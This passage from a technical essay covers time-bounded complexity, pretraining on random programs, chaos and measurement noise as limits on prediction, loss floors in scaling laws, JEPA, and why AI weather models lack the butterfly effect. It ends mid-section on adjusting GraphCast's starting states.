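Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. A program of 900 bits counts as simpler than one of 1,000 bits even if it would run until the stars burn out. A learner with a limited budget cannot use it, so for such a learner a complexity measure should include time. One version counts only programs that finish within t steps:

K^t(x) = min { ℓ(p) : U(p) = x within t steps }

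Another, named after the mathematician Leonid Levin, adds the logarithm of the running time to the length:

Kt(x) = min { ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p) }

Suppose the 1,000-bit program takes 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and the 900-bit program takes 2²⁰⁰. Their Levin costs are 1,040 and 1,100, so the longer program has the lower cost. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) used this idea to define the speed prior, a starting distribution for prediction that gives less probability to histories that take more computing to produce.

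The same work gives the example of a universe whose apparent noise comes from a short pseudorandom generator. Its full history has a short program, but an observer inside it records what looks like noise and cannot use the program without discovering it. Schmidhuber argues that radioactive decay may be like this and may contain regular patterns, though nobody has found any. The trained network that could not predict the binary digits of π was in a similar position, except that the short rule for generating them was already publicly known.

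Limited learners rely on simpler descriptions of complex processes. For example, calculating the path of every molecule in a bottle of gas from the laws of motion is infeasible, but a short formula relates the gas's pressure, volume and temperature. The formula describes the gas in less detail but is much more useful for predicting its pressure.

Conversely, a process with a very short description can require a very large model. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Finzi and colleagues about AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. The program that trained AlphaZero is short, so the trained network has low Kolmogorov complexity. The network is vastly larger than the program because it stores what the program worked out over millions of games, so it doesn't have to work everything out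 again at each move. A weather model probably does something similar with the equations of fluid motion. Its parameters hold consequences of the physics that would take too long to calculate from scratch, so the size of the law is a poor guide to the size of the model.

A weaker form of the error bound holds when computing is limited. In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) replaces the set of all programs with a smaller class, such as programs that finish in a reasonable time, and mixes over that class. The same proof then bounds the mixture's total excess loss against every source in the class, with the source's weight in the smaller mixture replacing 2^(−K(μ)). The bound does not cover sources outside the class. An atmosphere computed molecule by molecule lies outside any class that a weather model could represent, so the bound applies at best to a coarser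 description of the air, and the error of that description remains however much data the model receives.

### Only upper bounds

Since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, Schmidhuber concludes that physicists cannot expect to find the most compact description of the universe. Compressing a file shows only that its complexity is at most the combined size of the compressed file and the decompressor.

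The gap between a dataset's compressed size and its shortest description can be large. A general-purpose compressor such as gzip looks for repeated strings of bytes. It would barely shrink the orbit file, because the last digits of the coordinates look random, and its user might conclude that the planet was nearly as complex as noise. The 1,900-bit description is available only because Kepler and Newton found the law. Other datasets may follow similar laws that nobody has found yet.

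Most strings cannot be produced by a program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−c) programs shorter than n − c bits, so fewer than one in 2^c strings of n bits can be compressed by more than c bits. Schmidhuber concludes from this that learning is possible only in the few universes that are regular, since in the others the past gives no information about the future. The count cannot be used to determine whether a particular file that resists compression is incompressible.

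Measurements with compressors or trained models cannot settle whether physical data are simpler than text. If text appears simpler, that may only be because engineers have spent more effort on language models.

### Training on random programs

Researchers can also train a model on data that comes from neither people nor nature. A string of random characters is useless because nothing in it is predictable, but a random program turns random bits into output with some structure. Bloem repeats an old comparison in which a monkey at a computer produces the works of Shakespeare sooner than a monkey at a typewriter, because the first only has to type a program that prints them, while the second has to get every letter right.

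Grau-Moya and colleagues built a minimal computer with seven instructions, generated random programs for it, and ran each for up to 1,000 steps. They then trained neural networks to predict the outputs, which were at most 256 symbols long. They prove that an ideal network trained on unlimited samples would converge on a computable version of universal induction. The real networks fell far short of those conditions, but larger ones did better, and errors increased with the length of the program that produced the sequence, as expected from the error bound. On 15 algorithmic tasks that the networks had not trained on, such as reversing a string, accuracy rose only slightly.

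Many random programs print nothing interesting. Grau-Moya and colleagues obtained 137 times as many interesting programs by changing how they drew the instructions, and they prove that the change preserves universality. They also point out that language models train on text that matches the tasks people care about, because people wrote it, whereas random programs need not favour those tasks. Changing how the instructions are drawn does not fix this weakness by itself.

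Bloem used small neural networks with random parameters in place of programs. He passed random characters through one such network, returned the output to a pool of sequences, and later passed it through another network with new random parameters. He proved that, under mild conditions, each further pass can still generate everything the previous one could, and possibly more. After training on these sequences, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did better than chance at predicting each of six simple datasets it had not trained on. Larger versions did better still. The transformer beat a very simple statistical method, which predicts each character from at most the five before it, on only some of the datasets.

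Cowsik and colleagues have a second network, the generator, choose the programs. It starts from random parameters and writes short programs in a language with eight basic instructions. The computer runs them, and a learner network, also starting from random parameters, trains to predict the resulting bytes. The generator then receives a reward for each program and adjusts towards programs with higher rewards.

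The researchers rewarded programs according to whether their output would push the learner's parameters in the direction they had moved during the most recent half of training. Sequences the learner has mastered push the parameters very little, and noise pushes them in no consistent direction, so both earn little reward. The researchers had first considered rewarding programs that the learner found hard to predict, but a program can make its output arbitrarily hard to predict by mixing in random bytes.

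After 512 rounds the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. Among 164 million programs drawn at random, the researchers found none of these, only arithmetic sequences. The learner's loss on natural data fell too, although it had never trained on any. For learners with 1 million parameters, the losses in bits per byte were:

| Test data | Training on randomly drawn programs | Training on the generator's programs |
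|---|---|---|
| Web text | 7.75 | 5.34 |
| Small photographs | 7.83 | 5.96 |
| Audio, 8-bit | 3.93 | 2.27 |
| Human DNA | 3.02 | 2.29 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

These are large improvements on a poor starting point. The small learner did worse on text than a predictor using only the frequency of each character in English, which would need roughly 4.5 to 5 bits per character. The DNA file has eight symbols because it uses upper and lower case to mark repeated stretches. A predictor given the case and guessing among the four letters at random would need 2 bits, and the learner needed more.

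Cowsik and colleagues put more weight on the trend. As computing increases, the loss falls along a smooth curve towards a fitted floor. On most kinds of data, it falls about as fast as in published results for models trained directly on that kind of data. The exponent for text is 0.123, compared with 0.048 to 0.099 in the literature. But the floor is higher for a model that has never trained on real data, so a similar rate of fall does not imply similar performance. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters and could use at most 4,096 bytes of context. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's model reached much lower losses on Wikipedia, but it was more than ten times larger, could use far more context, and was trained on data from a narrower family of random systems.

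Even this method had some human influence. The researchers added ten shortcut instructions that stand for patterns common in human-written programs, and they tuned the training settings using the loss on web text and DNA. They also compared their method with training on random grammars, which produce nested phrases somewhat as human languages do. Training on the grammars worked better for text and code, while training on the generator's programs worked better for images, music and speech. A designer who knows something about the target data can still beat a universal method on it.

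*PRECOCIAL* (2026) makes more use of such knowledge. Its method searches for programs whose output prepares a network for later training on real data, and uses a language model to propose programs. On four datasets of language and code, the programs it found led to better predictions than hand-written ones or the language model's first attempt, regardless of how much real data followed. They also helped on datasets not used in the search. Because a language model helped produce the programs, the training data still depends indirectly on human writing.

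Cowsik and colleagues tried the same kind of preparation with a model of 24 million parameters. Their pretrained version converged after 320 million tokens of environmental sound, compared with 496 million for a version that started from random parameters. On small photographs, the pretrained version needed 421 million tokens and the other 588 million. By the end of training, the difference in loss between the two versions had shrunk considerably. These totals leave out the computing spent on the random programs.

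To explain why training on random programs helps but cannot replace real data, the researchers divide what a model learns into universal structure, which many sources share, and contingent information, which belongs to one particular world. Copying, counting and nesting are universal, and a model can learn them from programs. Contingent information, such as the five parameters of an orbit, this morning's pressure over Iceland or the English word for a dog, has to come from the world itself. Strictly, the laws of physics are also contingent, because a computer can run other laws just as well. They take few bits to write down, but a model trained only on random programs cannot determine which laws apply in our world.

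## Chaos and measurement noise as limits on prediction

Even a model that knew the laws of a physical process perfectly would make wrong predictions that more training could not correct. Instruments add random errors to their readings, and in a chaotic system a tiny error in the starting state grows until the forecast is no better than a guess.

### The two parts of a loss

A model's expected log loss is the sum of two terms:

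expected log loss = H(P) + D(P‖Q)

Here P is the distribution the data come from, and Q is the model's. H(P), the entropy, is the average of −log₂ P(x), which is the loss of a model that predicts with the true probabilities. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero if the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls H(P) the irreducible loss and D(P‖Q) the reducible loss.

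In the earlier example of passages that continue with either A or B, the entropy is 0.81 bits. The model that split its probability evenly had an error 0.19 bits above that, and the one that put 99% on A had an error 0.86 bits above it.

Instrument noise adds a term to the squared error. If each reading is the true value plus independent noise, then:

expected squared error = noise variance + variance of the true value given the inputs + (prediction − mean)²

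Only the last term comes from the model's errors. If a thermometer has a typical error of 0.5 °C, a perfect forecast checked against it will seem to be off by 0.5 °C, and a forecast that is typically off by 1 °C will seem to be off by 1.12 °C, the square root of 1 + 0.25.

The middle term depends on what the model receives. Someone who knows only today's temperature is less certain about tomorrow's than someone who also has a pressure map. A loss is therefore irreducible only for a particular set of inputs and a particular instrument.

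### Noise in the readings

A 1,900-bit program can reproduce the recorded orbit of a planet only if the record contains no measurement errors. Suppose instead that each coordinate has Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The entropy of that noise is about:

bits per value = log₂(σ/Δ) + ½ log₂(2πe) ≈ log₂(σ/Δ) + 2.05

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Δ is the smallest step the file records. If σ is ten times Δ, the noise in each value takes 3.32 + 2.05, or about 5.4, bits to encode, and no model can reduce this. An orbit sampled 1,000 times has 2,000 coordinates, so its noise takes about 10,700 bits, more than five times as many as the program and its parameters.

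The noise in a million samples takes up about 10.7 million bits, while a million words of English take up roughly 6 million. By this measure the noisy orbit contains more information than the text, though almost all of it is instrument error.

A model can still learn the orbit more precisely than the instrument measures it, because independent errors average out. Fitting five parameters to 2,000 coordinates by least squares leaves a typical error in the calculated positions of √(5/2,000), or 5%, of the measurement noise.

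Measurement errors that follow a pattern don't average out, but a model can learn them. For example, a model trained on raw aircraft thermometer readings lowers its loss by predicting readings that are slightly too warm.

### Chaos with a single growth rate

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a drastically simplified model of air that rises when heated from below. It has three variables:

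dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

These equations contain no randomness and fit into a very short program. Yet two runs that start from almost the same state soon have little to do with each other. While the difference between them is small, it grows on average by a factor of e^(λt) in time t, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent. If a forecast is useful until its error reaches some tolerance, its horizon is:

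T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

For Lorenz's system, the largest Lyapunov exponent λ is about 0.906 per time unit, so small errors double about every 0.77 units. An initial error of one thousandth of the tolerance gives a prediction horizon of about 7.6 units. Measuring ten times more precisely adds only about 2.5 units. A forecast for 100 units ahead would need an initial error about 10³⁹ times smaller than the tolerance.

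The exponent is a long-run average, and errors grow faster from some states than from others. The formula also stops applying once the error is as large as the system's normal variation. After that, a model can still learn how often each state occurs, just as a climatologist can know how often it rains in June without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next June.

Chaos also adds to the log loss. The entropy rate of a chaotic system is the amount of new information it produces per unit of time. According to Pesin's relation, which holds for many chaotic systems but not all, this rate equals the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. Lorenz's system has one positive exponent, 0.906 nats per time unit, or about 1.3 bits. The equations are deterministic, so these bits must come from digits of the starting state that were too small to record at first and became visible as errors grew.

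If an instrument records all three variables 100 times per time unit for 10 units, with the same noise as in the orbit example, the noise contributes about 16,100 bits to the loss and chaos about 13. Chaos accounts for less than a thousandth of the loss, but it determines how far ahead anyone can forecast.

### Lorenz's 1969 argument

If errors grow at a single rate, better measurement always extends the forecast, even if only a little. Lorenz came to think that this isn't true of the atmosphere. Lorenz (1969) proposed in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* that some fluids governed by deterministic equations are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems".

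Small structures in the atmosphere change faster than large ones. A thunderstorm can form within an hour, while a low-pressure system takes days to develop. An error in a small structure soon grows as large as the structure, then spoils the forecast of structures twice the size, and so on. Measuring finer detail adds steps to the beginning of this chain, but each added step takes less time than the one after it.

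Suppose the error takes one day to pass from structures of 500 km to structures of 1,000 km. In one standard type of turbulence, the time is proportional to the size raised to the power 2/3, so each halving of the size multiplies it by 0.63. The step from 250 to 500 km takes 0.63 days and the one from 125 to 250 km takes 0.40. The total is:

1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7 days

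Observing everything down to 125 km gives a prediction horizon of about 2 days. Also observing every smaller gust and eddy would add at most 0.7 days.

Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, call this the "real" butterfly effect. Lorenz's 1963 system is chaotic but lacks the effect because it has no range of scales. The researchers found the effect in two physics-based models of the atmosphere, where the smallest initial differences grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two. AI weather models do not reproduce it.

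Whether the real atmosphere has a finite limit of this kind depends on how its energy is spread over the scales. Lorenz assumed that energy falls with the −5/3 power of the wavenumber, which is higher for smaller structures, as in the turbulence example above. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that a −3 power fits both theory and observations better at the scale of large weather systems. With a −3 power, every step in the chain takes the same time, so the sum grows without limit and each halving of the finest observed scale extends the forecast by the same amount, as in the 1963 system.

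The atmosphere's energy spectrum seems to follow a −3 power law at large scales and a −5/3 power law at smaller ones. In a thesis that used simplified turbulence models with this combination, Leung found that the −3 range substantially damps the fast error growth. The fast growth may appear only when global forecast models begin to resolve structures of a few kilometres.

The two-week limit that forecasters often give for weather prediction dates from 1966, though many credit it to Lorenz's 1969 argument. Meteorologists estimated it from a computer model in which errors doubled about every five days, or grew about sevenfold in two weeks. The estimate came from this single growth rate, and a better starting state could extend it. Lorenz (1975) wrote that the theory behind the eventual loss of predictability gives no information about how fast it happens.

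Durran and Gingrich (2014) concluded that large-scale errors, rather than errors that have spread up from the smallest scales, may often limit forecasts of medium-sized weather systems. Better observations can reduce large-scale errors, so the two-week limit is best read as an estimate for a certain quality of observation and modelling, and the hard limit is probably longer.

### Floors in fitted scaling laws

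For most real data nobody can calculate the entropy from known equations and known noise. Researchers instead train models of increasing size and extrapolate. Henighan and colleagues did this in 2020 with transformers trained on images, video and other data, and fitted the loss to:

L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is the model's size or the compute used in training, α determines how fast the loss falls, and L∞ is a constant floor. If a transformer of unlimited size with unlimited data could match the true distribution exactly, the floor would equal the entropy of the data.

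In the results for web photographs, the floor is harder to reach as images become more detailed. Computing is measured in petaflop-days, where one petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.

| Image size in pixels | Raw size | Fitted floor | Computing needed to come within 1.4 bits of the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 1,536 bits | about 870 bits | 1.9 × 10³ |
| 16 × 16 | 6,144 bits | about 2,900 bits | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ |
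| 32 × 32 | 24,576 bits | about 9,800 bits | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |

The largest models, with about a billion parameters, came within a few bits of the floor for the 8 × 8 images. The last figure in the table is a very long extrapolation, so it shows only that the floor is out of reach. For language, the researchers found no meaningful floor, even with data from the largest models of the time, so they could not use this method to compare the entropy of text with that of images.

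Later studies of physical data show how easily other sources of error can be mistaken for entropy. In *How Far Can 5,500 Hours of Driving Take You?*, Besnier, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained video models of different sizes on recordings from cars. After 10 million training clips, the loss followed 0.0595 + 0.1041 · N^(−0.2125), where N is the number of parameters in millions. Extrapolating each model size to unlimited training gave a loss floor of 0.147 for a model with 1.6 million parameters and 0.078 for one with 1.1 billion. Because the floor falls as the model grows, at least part of it must come from the model rather than the traffic.

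The training method also contributes to Besnier and colleagues' loss floor. Their models receive a video clip mixed with random noise and learn to predict the difference between the clip and the noise, with squared error as the loss. Different pairs of clip and noise can produce the same mixture, so even a perfect model could not always predict the difference exactly.

Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, found a loss floor that depends on the inputs. They trained models to sort simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions, into ten types. The fitted floor was 0.32, whereas guessing evenly among the ten types would give 2.30. Giving the models more information about each particle lowered the floor but barely changed how quickly extra data helped. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) proves that reversible changes to the data do not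 change the scaling exponents, while changes that destroy information can raise the floor. A model trained on a weather archive that leaves out small clouds should therefore have a higher floor when predicting anything that depends on those clouds.

Some plateaus come from a shortage of data. Subramanian, Nigmetov and colleagues (2026), in *On Neural Scaling Laws for Weather Emulation through Continual Training*, trained weather models on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2016 and extrapolated the trend to two larger runs. Both levelled off before reaching the predicted loss. The models had gone through the same data about 6 and 14 times, and the researchers consider overfitting the most likely explanation. *Predict before you train* (2026) raises the same possibility for earlier studies of particle jets, which used about a tenth as much data. Developers of text models can often collect more text, but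 the weather record grows by only one year each year.

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Global Weather Models*, compared five weather models on six-hour forecasts and described the results without a floor on the loss. For Aurora, the model that gained most from data, ten times as much training data cut the loss by a factor of up to 3.2. So chaos and noise did not yet noticeably limit these models at six hours.

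*Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (Kiefer, Balaprakash and Wang, 2026) used the same kind of model as Subramanian and colleagues and measured forecast errors up to ten days ahead. Extra computing helped less as forecasts reached further ahead, and much less at ten days than at six hours. Chaos would produce this pattern, since a smaller error at the first step only delays the growth of later errors. But the study does not separate errors due to the atmosphere from those the models add by starting each step from their own previous prediction.

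*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical models, which can have different slopes in different ranges. A loss floor fitted with such a law is therefore weak evidence about the data's entropy.

### Whether a loss floor limits capability

A model near its loss floor may still have more to learn, and noisy physical data don't necessarily teach less than text. In the noisy orbit example, a model that has worked out the planet's path exactly still has a loss of 5.4 bits per coordinate. The 10,700 bits it cannot predict contain no information about planets, so the model loses no useful ability by failing to predict them.

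The loss can also hide how much a model has left to learn. Suppose another model has learned nothing about gravity and predicts by smoothly extending the recent readings, with an error variance one tenth of the noise variance. If its stated uncertainty is correct, its loss is only ½ log₂ 1.1, or about 0.07 bits per coordinate, above the floor, a difference of 1.3%. Yet only the first model can predict where the planet will be in ten orbits' time.

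Henighan and colleagues found something similar in real images when they trained their models of 32 × 32 photographs further to recognise objects. Accuracy kept improving smoothly with model size, even where the loss on the photographs had almost stopped falling. The researchers concluded that the last few bits above the floor can contain much of the important meaning.

Some unpredictable bits are still worth learning. A model cannot predict the name of a new town the first time it appears, but the name will occur again. Text is full of such information because people mostly write to tell readers something they don't know. A sensor's random error, by contrast, never recurs, so a bit of loss on text is likely to be worth more than a bit of loss on raw measurements. This is a reason to expect a model to learn less per byte from measurements, but it does not limit what the model can eventually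 learn.

Chaos prevents reliable weather forecasts for a particular afternoon months away if the starting state is too uncertain, no matter how intelligent the forecaster is. This is true of a person, a model trained on text and a model trained on weather. The limit matters less for acting than for forecasting, because someone who keeps observing can keep correcting, as a pilot does when hit by a gust that was unpredictable ten minutes earlier.

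A model of limited size has to divide its parameters between important and unimportant parts of the data. In a video of a street, a tree's leaves may take up far more bits than a child who is about to step off the kerb. Log loss weights every bit equally, so a small model may learn to predict the leaves before it learns to predict the child.

### Predicting a representation instead of the data

In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed to avoid this waste by not predicting pixels at all. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a network called the encoder turns the visible part of the data, x, into a list of numbers known as a representation. An encoder does the same for the hidden part, y. A second network, the predictor, then tries to get from the first representation to the second:

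loss = distance between Pred(Enc(x)) and Enc(y)

The encoder is trained too, so it can lower the loss by leaving out whatever the predictor cannot predict. Its representation of a tree in the wind might include the swaying of the branches but not the position of every leaf. LeCun also allowed for an extra input to the predictor that selects among possible futures, such as a car turning left or right. Meta has since trained video models on this principle, including V-JEPA 2.

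An encoder that outputs zeros for every input has a loss of zero but has learned nothing, a failure called collapse. Developers prevent it by penalizing representations that vary too little between examples, or by computing the target with a slowly changing copy of the encoder. These safeguards are design choices, so people again influence what the model retains.

A more serious objection is that a feature's predictability does not determine its importance. A representation may keep a logo in the corner of a video because the logo never changes and is therefore perfectly predictable. A brake light coming on matters a great deal but is hard to predict, and the basic loss gives the encoder no reason to keep it unless it helps predict something later.

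The loss also has no fixed unit. Halving every number in the representation halves the distance without any gain in knowledge, so the loss is not measured in bits and cannot be used to compare models with different encoders. It can still follow a regular curve within one family of models. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fitted a curve to the prediction errors of such robot models with up to 2 billion parameters and extrapolated it to models with 4 and 8 billion. The best curve included a floor and bent more than an ordinary power law, and its errors on the larger models were two to three times smaller than the power law's. That floor describes the representation the models learned and is not an estimate of the entropy of the robots' surroundings.

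It is also unclear how much of a disadvantage predicting the data itself is. Squared error causes blur in models that output a single value, but a model that outputs probabilities can learn how leaves usually move without predicting each leaf's movement. The photograph models that kept improving at object recognition predicted every pixel. If JEPA has an advantage, it would have to be better performance for the same amount of computing.

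Predicting representations also makes a model's predictions harder to check, which is a drawback for people who want to foresee what the model will do. Anyone can compare a forecast of tomorrow's pressure with a barometer reading, but a prediction made of a few hundred learned numbers has to go through another trained network before a person can check it, and that network can make mistakes.

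## Why AI weather models lack the butterfly effect

In physics-based weather models, as in Lorenz's 1969 argument, errors in the smallest structures spread to the largest so fast that better measurements eventually stop improving the forecast. AI models forecast at least as well by most measures, but researchers have yet to find one that shows this butterfly effect for physical reasons. The most likely cause is information missing from the training data.

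### Training on single steps

Most AI weather models are a network that computes:

x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t))

Here x(t) is the state of the atmosphere at time t, and Δt is a fixed step, often between 6 and 24 hours. Developers usually train the network on about 40 years of ERA5 to reduce the error one step ahead, and some then train it over several consecutive steps, up to three days in GraphCast's case. A ten-day forecast takes ten steps of 24 hours or 240 steps of one hour. Each step starts from the previous output, so shorter steps give errors many more chances to build up.

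Huawei's Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, with time steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours. Longer steps give better forecasts, so the usual procedure takes as few steps as possible. A forecast for 31 hours ahead uses the 24-hour, 6-hour and 1-hour networks once each.

### Small differences that stay small

To look for the butterfly effect, researchers run a model several times from almost identical states and measure how far the forecasts drift apart. The usual measure is the difference kinetic energy:

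DKE = var(u) + var(v)

Here u and v are the eastward and northward wind, often at a height of about 9 km, and the variance is taken across the forecasts.

In a first test, Selz and Craig (2023) compared Pangu-Weather with ICON, a German physics-based model. They used five starting states that differed by amounts typical of the errors in ECMWF's own starting states, then repeated the runs with differences a thousand times smaller. With the full-sized differences, the spread grew at similar rates in both models. With the tiny ones, ICON's spread grew very fast for the first three hours, then slowed quickly and settled at the ordinary rate after about two days. Pangu-Weather's spread grew only by a factor of 3.1 in three days and ended five orders of magnitude below ICON's. Since difference kinetic energy (DKE) is a squared quantity, the differences in wind were roughly 300 times too small.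 Pangu-Weather's results would wrongly imply that ever better measurements could extend forecasts without limit.

Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) repeated the test with six AI models of very different designs. In the finest ICON simulation, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours. Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a much larger model, showed no fast growth. GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and NeuralGCM showed some, but it came from numerical noise. When FourCastNet and NeuralGCM ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors, their fast growth vanished, and GraphCast's spread shrank about fivefold. The noise covered the map evenly, while ICON's differences first appeared where it was raining.

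These tests mostly used models that give one forecast for each starting state. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that generate a range of forecasts: GenCast, FourCastNet 3, AIFS-ENS and a probabilistic version of NeuralGCM. In all four, the spread between forecasts moved towards larger scales over five days, as it should. At scales of around 400 km, NeuralGCM's spread started at less than a tenth of the correct size and stayed too small.

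This is weaker evidence than the earlier tests. The other three models' spread at 400 km was already at its maximum at the start, so it could not have grown quickly there. Chen and colleagues also used only one start date, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig had chosen for its many thunderstorms over North America. Separately, the three models without a physics-based core had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but did not pass it from small scales to large ones as ECMWF's physics-based forecasts do. That difference may matter more for trust in these models.

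Selz did not find the failure surprising. Observing the butterfly effect directly would require two nearly identical Earths. A reanalysis covers only one, and its errors are far larger than a butterfly's influence, so a network trained on it can learn only how errors of today's size grow.

### Predicting the past

Hassanzadeh and colleagues approached the problem by training networks to run backwards:

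x(t − Δt) = NN(x(t))

The backcasting network used the same ERA5 data and architecture as a forecasting network, but with the inputs and outputs swapped, so it predicted earlier weather from later weather. The score for both networks was the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal in the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, about 5.5 km up. Meteorologists usually call a forecast useful while this correlation is above 0.6. The forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 9.1 days and the backcasts for 6.5 days.

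That the past was harder to predict than the future is less surprising than that anyone could predict it at all. Heat in a metal bar shows the difficulty. A ripple in the bar's temperature fades as:

T(k, t) = T(k, 0) · e^(−κk²t)

Here κ measures how fast heat spreads, and k is larger for shorter ripples. Suppose one ripple fades to a thousandth of its size in an hour. A ripple half as long has twice the k and so four times the exponent, and fades to a trillionth. A calculation that runs back one hour must therefore multiply the short ripple by a trillion, along with any measurement or rounding error of the same length. Errors of even shorter length grow faster and soon swamp the result.

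Lorenz's 1963 system has Lyapunov exponents of about 0.91, 0 and −14.57. The negative exponent means that nearby states move towards those the system normally visits. Running the system backwards in time flips the signs, so errors grow 16 times faster than they do forwards and push the calculation into states the system never reaches.

ERA5 is not a closed system, because observations keep correcting it, and this could have affected the result. Hassanzadeh and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with data from PlaSim, a simplified climate simulator that receives no observations. Backcasting still worked, although the gap between forecasts and backcasts was wider.

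The networks succeed because they estimate which earlier state most plausibly led to the present one, rather than running equations backwards, and their training data contain only states that occurred. The data also leave out the small, fast motions where friction and mixing are strongest, so what remains looks more reversible than the real atmosphere, though not fully reversible. The gap between forecasts and backcasts was widest in the tropics, where heat released by clouds makes the weather especially irreversible, and very long backcasts became unstable or unphysical.

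### Coarse-graining

Coarse-graining means leaving small or fast detail, or whole variables, out of recorded data. ERA5 is coarse-grained in all of these ways, since its grid points are 31 km apart, its data are hourly, and models train on only some of its variables. Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that this one property explains why AI models forecast accurately, lack the butterfly effect and can predict the past.

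They could not test this on the atmosphere, because no complete record of it exists. They used Lorenz 96 instead, an artificial system with 8 slow variables, X, that stand for large-scale weather, and 256 fast ones, Y, that stand for small-scale processes:

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − Σⱼ Yᵢ,ⱼ

dYᵢ,ⱼ/dt = −100 Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₁(Yᵢ,ⱼ₊₂ − Yᵢ,ⱼ₋₁) − 10 Yᵢ,ⱼ + Xᵢ

Each X interacts with its neighbours and its own 32 Ys. The −Xᵢ and −10 Yᵢ,ⱼ terms act like friction, which is ten times stronger for the fast Y variables. By convention, one time unit represents about five days of weather.

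The researchers trained twelve networks with the same architecture and squared-error loss, six to predict the future and six to predict the past. Some learned from X alone and others from both X and Y, with time steps equivalent to 36 minutes, 3 hours or 6 hours. The table compares the true equations with the networks trained on the most complete and the most coarse-grained data.

| | True equations | Trained on X and Y every 36 minutes | Trained on X every 6 hours |
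|---|---|---|---|
| Time for a tiny error in X to double | 3.8 hours | 3.1 hours | 30 hours |
| Fast, butterfly-like growth of errors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicting the past | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Error of forecasts 4.5 days ahead | – | About 7 times larger | Baseline |

Networks trained only on the slow variables still lacked the butterfly effect when their time step was as short as the one used to generate the data. In this system, leaving out the fast variables mattered more than using a longer time step.

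The coarse-grained network forecasts better because tiny errors grow about eight times more slowly in it. It learns the average effect of the fast variables on the slow ones without tracking each fast variable. In physics-based models, the approximate formulas for small-scale processes are a major source of error. A finer grid reduces the dependence on these formulas but also adds motions whose errors grow fast.

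But the sevenfold difference probably has a second cause. The networks trained on complete data had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 with the same number of layers and units. Their error on X after a single 36-minute step was nearly as large as the coarse-grained network's after six hours. They therefore made larger errors and also amplified them faster, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

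Pangu-Weather has four networks with different time steps, which allowed a similar test on real weather. Nobody had run the 1-hour and 3-hour networks continuously before, because they are meant to fill gaps between longer steps. Forecasts were useful for 9.3 days with only the 24-hour network and 2.0 days with only the 1-hour network. But with the 1-hour network, tiny differences between starting states grew quickly, first at small scales and then at larger ones.

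The 1-hour network may have learned faster physics, but it takes 48 steps to make a two-day forecast, so errors could pile up even if it had not. The number of steps alone would not explain why smaller starting differences grew faster, since those runs all used the same network. But the 1-hour network also generated small-scale variation that ERA5 barely contains, and became unstable near the poles. The fastest growth did not always occur where it rained. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect in the network. They kept the precision and hardware fixed, which ruled out the numerical noise that misled earlier tests.

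### Is averaging to blame?

A rival explanation is that training on squared error blurs the forecasts, removing the small structures needed to start fast error growth. Selz and Craig do attribute part of the AI models' smoothness to this training.

Three results suggest that averaging isn't the main cause. In Lorenz 96, all twelve networks were trained with squared error, yet small differences grew quickly when the training data were complete. GenCast, which draws samples instead of averaging, also lacks a physical butterfly effect. ICON on an 80-km grid is about as smooth as most of the AI models, but tiny initial errors still grew quickly in it.

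The two explanations overlap, though. Training on squared error makes a model average over the futures that fit the same recorded present, and there are several of these when the record leaves out variables. With every variable included, the present state would almost determine the next one, leaving almost nothing to average. Averaging may therefore add to the effect of incomplete data, even if it can't explain the missing butterfly effect on its own.

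The ICON result also counts against a simple version of the coarse-graining explanation. A physics-based model on a coarse grid keeps the butterfly effect, probably because its formulas for thunderstorms still react sharply to small changes. The effect apparently depends on whether a model's rules for the processes it doesn't resolve react to small changes, and a network learns those rules from data that doesn't show the small changes.

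### Month-long forecasts made with hindsight

If large-scale weather is really as well behaved as the AI models suggest, forecasts could reach much further than two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, looked for starting states from which GraphCast would make such forecasts. They left the network's parameters alone and adjusted the starting state:

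xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − η ∂L/∂xᵢ

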